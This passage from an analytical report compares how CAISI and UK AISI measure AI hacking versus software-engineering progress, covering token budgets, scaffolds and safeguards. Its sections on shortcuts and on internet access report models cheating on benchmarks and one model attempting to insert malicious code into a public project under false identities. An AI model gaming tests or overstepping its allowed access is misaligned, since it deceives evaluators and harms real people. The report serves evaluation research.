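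The tests also changed between CAISI's two reports. In May, the overall score gave equal weight to five domains, including abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 79%. None of the 15 benchmarks that CAISI describes in its July report test abstract reasoning. Dropping a domain in which another Chinese model did badly probably helped GLM-5.2, so its six-month lag is not strictly comparable with DeepSeek V4 Pro's eight-month lag.

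A deeper problem is that the formula gives each model a single ability. GPT-5.5's odds of success should then be 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's on every task, but the two tied at 96% on one of the mathematics tests. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* also names mathematics as the only area where DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, the odds calculated from their average scores differed by a factor of about five. Averaging over easy and hard tasks makes such ratios smaller than they are on individual tasks, but it could reduce a 14-fold advantage to a tie only if nearly all the tasks were far too easy or far too hard for both models. CAISI defends the formula as simple and good at predicting results. It may well predict most results correctly and still hide the differences between domains that matter for comparing cyber with software.

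Fitting cyber separately reduces this problem, but UK AISI and CAISI estimated Kimi K3's cyber score from ExploitBench alone. They gave the score a wider confidence interval, which can't account for the possibility that Kimi K3 is better or worse at other kinds of hacking. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview rank in a different order on ExploitBench than on CTF-Archive-Diamond, so a score from either benchmark alone could be quite inaccurate.

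The institutes may also get less out of open-weight models than the models' users do. UK AISI says its set-up probably underestimates the models' abilities slightly, because it didn't tune its tools or prompts to them. Better tuning would shorten the measured cyber lag, and might shorten the software lag too, since CAISI uses the same simple scaffold for PortBench and its hacking challenges.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, object to measuring the gap over several years with one fixed set of benchmarks, because old tests become too easy to separate new models and new tests are too hard for old ones. CAISI's method partly avoids this by combining old and new benchmarks on one scale. Its cyber score, for example, includes the older Cybench and CVE-Bench alongside ExploitBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. But CAISI can link the old and new tests only through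 models that took both. If those models were unusually good at the new tests, CAISI would underestimate how hard the new tests are, and models that took only the new tests would get scores that are too low.

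## How test conditions affect the comparison

For every test, the institutes choose a token budget, a scaffold, a safeguard setting and a set of tasks. Any of these can change a cyber score without changing the software score. A setting that lowers all models' cyber scores equally makes the models look weaker at hacking than at programming, but it doesn't affect the measured pace of progress. A setting distorts that pace only if it affects newer models more than older ones, or if an institute changes it partway through a series.

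### Token budgets

AISI's usual cap of 2.5 million tokens on narrow cyber tasks lowers scores. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens, which is 2.3 doublings, let models solve about another 8% of the tasks, or about 3.4% per doubling.

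AISI was unsure whether this would hold for software, because METR's results suggested it might not for some tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with unusually large budgets on the software benchmarks Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Pro (problems from real software projects). The software rows below start from the largest budgets that testers typically use.

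| Test | Increase in budget | Gain | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 to 10 million | 1.3 points | 2.8 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 to 30 million | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks | 10 to 50 million | 8% of tasks newly solved | 3.4% of tasks |

The comparison is rough because the software gains are in average success, while the cyber figure counts newly solved tasks, and because the Terminal-Bench gain is uncertain by about a point either way. Still, command-line software tasks seem to benefit from extra tokens about as much as hacking tasks do, while SWE-Bench Pro tasks hardly benefit. A tight token budget therefore biases the comparison against cyber when the software test resembles SWE-Bench Pro, but perhaps not when it resembles Terminal-Bench.

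A small enough token budget also lowers software scores. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. AISI's cyber cap is near the bottom of that range, while many software tests already allow more.

The cap also makes progress in hacking look slower, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. One recent model's 80% time horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. Because older models gained less, AISI's cyber trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. Nobody has published a matching pair of trends for software, but McFadyen and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They estimated how much a newer model generation raises the chance that a model can solve a task at all, given a large budget. The effect was twice as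 large for AISI's cyber tasks as for Terminal-Bench, and 14 times as large as for SWE-Bench Pro. Part of the difference may reflect the choice of models, because only the cyber data included Claude Mythos Preview.

A token cap cuts off long tasks first. AISI found that the fewest tokens any model needed for a task grew roughly in proportion to the human completion time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. If tokens were the only limit, a budget 20 times as large would allow tasks 20 to 72 times as long. The measured horizons grew only six- or sevenfold with the larger budget, so models often still fail for other reasons.

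On long attacks, whether a model succeeds at all can depend on its token budget. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a company network, with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. If AISI had applied the cap it uses for narrow tasks, it would have seen no completions in April 2026 and no sudden jump in its cyber range results.

CAISI's token budgets are larger than they look, because its weighted tokens barely count text that the model rereads. In the earlier example of a model fixing a bug, 492,000 weighted tokens corresponded to 10.2 million tokens read and written. With the same mix of new and reread text, CAISI's cap of 1 million weighted tokens for CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench would allow about 21 million ordinary tokens. If AISI counts rereading in full, that is about eight times its cap for narrow cyber tasks. Scores from the two institutes' hacking tests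 are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

Within CAISI's results, the shared token cap doesn't obviously favour either domain. SWE-bench Verified, however, gets half that many tokens. CAISI notes that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other testers' scores, probably because of its prompt, scaffold and token budget. The smaller budget can only lower software scores relative to cyber scores, though probably not by much if extra tokens raise scores on SWE-bench Verified as little as they do on SWE-Bench Pro.

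Token weighting can also affect rankings. A model that writes a million tokens of reasoning uses up the whole budget for a hacking challenge, while one that writes little and rereads a lot can work much longer. A model that writes at length only on hacking challenges would rank lower in cyber but not in software engineering.

### Scaffolds and repeated submissions

In AISI's trials, a better scaffold raised a cyber score by nearly 10 percentage points and matched an earlier result with 13% of the tokens. That saving is like having a budget 7.7 times as large, or 2.9 doublings. At about 3.4 points per doubling, the larger budget would add about 10 points, which roughly agrees with the measured gain. A simple scaffold therefore lowers cyber scores in much the same way as a small budget.

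Scaffolding once had a larger effect on software engineering results. UK AISI used SWE-bench to compare the best agents from outside developers with the best models in a basic ReAct scaffold. The gap was widest in late 2024, when better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. It later shrank, possibly because the benchmark was close to its ceiling or because developers hadn't yet built scaffolds for the newest models.

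When the gap between the basic agent and the best agent shrinks, a software series that uses a basic scaffold throughout could exaggerate how quickly the best available agents improved. For example, if the basic agent's success rate rises from 35% to 70% while the best agent's rises from 49% to 72%, the basic agent's odds of success grow 4.3-fold, but the best agent's grow only 2.7-fold. AISI has published no similar series for cyber, so the effect on the comparison over time is unknown.

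Testers also decide whether a model may try again after a wrong answer. In the cyber data that McFadyen and colleagues used, models were told whether they had completed the task and could continue if they hadn't. In software engineering benchmarks, a model that submits a bug fix usually gets no such feedback, because the scoring tests are hidden.

When McFadyen and colleagues allowed repeated submissions on the software benchmarks, scores rose by 14.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 10.4 on Terminal-Bench. Most of the gain remained when the models weren't told whether an answer was right. This is partly because a task counted as solved if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Comparing a cyber test that allows many submissions with a software test that allows one could therefore make models look weaker at programming by 10 points or more.

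### Answers found online and other shortcuts

Models can also score too high by cheating. In November 2025, CAISI published a review of transcripts recording what models did in its past tests. An AI tool searched the transcripts for cheating, and people checked each case of successful cheating it reported.

| Shortcut | Test | Successful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flag or a walkthrough online | Cybench (40 tasks) | GPT-5 three, o3 one |
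| Reading a newer version of the code, with the bug already fixed | SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | o3 two |
| Passing the tests without properly fixing the bug | SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | o4-mini five |
| Causing the required damage without using the intended vulnerability | CVE-Bench (15 tasks) | several, by five models |

The software cases barely affect the scores. Each model attempted each SWE-bench Verified task once, so o3's two cases account for 0.4 points and o4-mini's five for 1 point. GPT-5's three cases on Cybench would account for up to 7.5 points if it attempted each task once, and less if it had more attempts. Online answers therefore biased this comparison in favour of cyber, but they can't explain GPT-5's lead of almost 27 points over Claude Opus 4 on Cybench in CAISI's 2025 table.

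In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially crafted request that would trap a server in an endless loop. It flooded the server with random data instead, and the server stopped responding. The scoring program counted this as a success because it checked only the state of the server. Several models found loopholes in the same few tasks, which inflated some CVE-Bench scores but may not have changed the ranking much.

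Searching for answers can also make progress look faster. On Cybench, CAISI found that only o3 and the newer GPT-5 succeeded this way, while none of the older models it checked did. As models get better at using the internet, scores on public hacking challenges can rise even if hacking ability doesn't. The same could happen on public software benchmarks, although CAISI found fewer cases there relative to the number of tasks.

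CAISI allowed internet access during SWE-bench Verified so that models could install the software packages they needed. It said it was changing how it ran its tests and planned to adopt an updated CVE-Bench that closes several loopholes. Models are less likely to find solutions to unpublished tests such as PortBench, since those solutions shouldn't be online.

AISI looked for the same behaviour in its cyber tests, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat. The models searched for solutions, attacked machines outside the task or probed the testing software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports attempts in 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for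 Mythos Preview.

Attempts to cheat shouldn't have inflated AISI's published scores. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing results, and to the best of its knowledge no reported success came from cheating. It says this may become harder to ensure as models improve. Any successful cheating that went unnoticed would probably have favoured OpenAI's models over Anthropic's. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, so there is less reason to expect a steady upward bias in its trend.

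In at least one case, cheating has caused much more trouble in software tests than in hacking tests. METR's software time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depends so heavily on how METR counts cheating that it is of little use for comparison with Sol's hacking results.

### Safeguards

Suppose a model would solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks but refuses one attempt in ten, regardless of difficulty. Its measured score is 0.9 × 60% = 54%, while its bug-fixing score stays the same. If a developer makes each new model refuse more often, its models' hacking ability will seem to improve more slowly than it does.

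The institutes reduce this bias by switching off some of the safeguards. CAISI did this in July 2026 for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. AISI switched off the cyber filters on GPT-5.6 Sol and the two GPT-6 Astra models. Open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 have no such filters when CAISI runs them on its own servers.

CAISI tested the models with their developers' trained-in safeguards still in place. If Opus 4.8 was otherwise as good as GPT-5.5 at the hacking challenges, it would have had to refuse about 31% of attempts to account for the whole 22-point gap between them. A much lower refusal rate could still explain a few points of the gap.

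How often a model refuses depends on how the task is worded. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and it refused most of them. It never refused to work on ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for exploits but don't mention a crime. Capture-the-flag challenges also look like exercises, so safety training may have little effect on them. A model that refuses a chatbot user's request for malware could still get a full score on these challenges.

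Transcripts can show how often refusals and faulty tools affect test results. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts that looked for these and other problems. Publishing a refusal rate next to each cyber score would let readers distinguish a model that refuses tasks from one that can't do them.

### Changes to the tasks and the models

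AISI's narrow cyber suite had 95 tasks in May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and had grown to 96 by July. But AISI doesn't use every task in every study. It compared open-weight and closed models on 70 tasks, McFadyen and colleagues used 71, and AISI's comparison of token use with human time covered 78.

Adding harder tasks to a cyber test can lower the average score even if models haven't got worse. If a model succeeds on 80% of the original 70 tasks but only 50% of 26 new ones, its average over all 96 is 72%. Plotting the two averages as one series would show an 8-point drop, although the model hasn't changed. Using the same 70 tasks for every model avoids this, but the scores can't show further progress once the best models solve all 70.

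Progress would look too fast if AISI plotted the newer, stronger checkpoint of Mythos Preview at the older one's date. For example, if the checkpoint were two months newer than its plotted date and time horizons doubled every 4.7 months, its time horizon would be about a third too long for that date.

METR tested only an early version of Mythos Preview on software, which biases the comparison in favour of cyber. UK AISI states which checkpoint it tested and says that its estimates can change noticeably with later versions of the same model. A long series of results needs a separate date for each version and, ideally, the same version tested in both domains.

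### Internet access after the 2026 pause

Until the summer of 2026, AISI normally gave models open internet access in its cyber tests, which a real attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* says that when seven models were tested on two ranges that July, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Most of this came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which in one case tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to get it approved.

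AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that AISI could resume most evaluations. AISI had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed their design.

Tighter internet access could lower cyber scores, since models had used the internet to download hacking tools. Monitoring could also lower them if it blocks a step that earlier models could take. But the redesign could raise some scores, because AISI is adding checks that the intended route to a solution works. In several July runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it had to go out of bounds to solve the task.

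The net effect of test conditions may be small. Removing a tool hardly changed average scores in the 2025 international exercise. But that exercise used weaker models and easier tasks, so it is only limited evidence about long attacks on well-defended networks.

The new restrictions could change AISI's cyber scores but not its software scores. Conditions for the software tests stay much the same because AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its non-cyber evaluations. If cyber scores grew more slowly after October 2026 while software scores kept rising, the restrictions would be one possible explanation.

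The pause does not necessarily distort the trend. AISI's charts use release dates, so a model tested two months late still appears in the right place, but a model that AISI never tests is missing. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the two companies would not let AISI test new models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra nevertheless appeared in UK AISI's December results. If the best hacking model were missing, the cyber series would understate progress, while anyone could still run public software benchmarks on the model after its release.

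AISI could measure the effect of the new conditions by rerunning a few older models under them and comparing the scores with the original ones. In AISI's earlier tests, an attempt at a narrow task with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so five attempts at each of the 70 tasks would cost about $3,500 per model.
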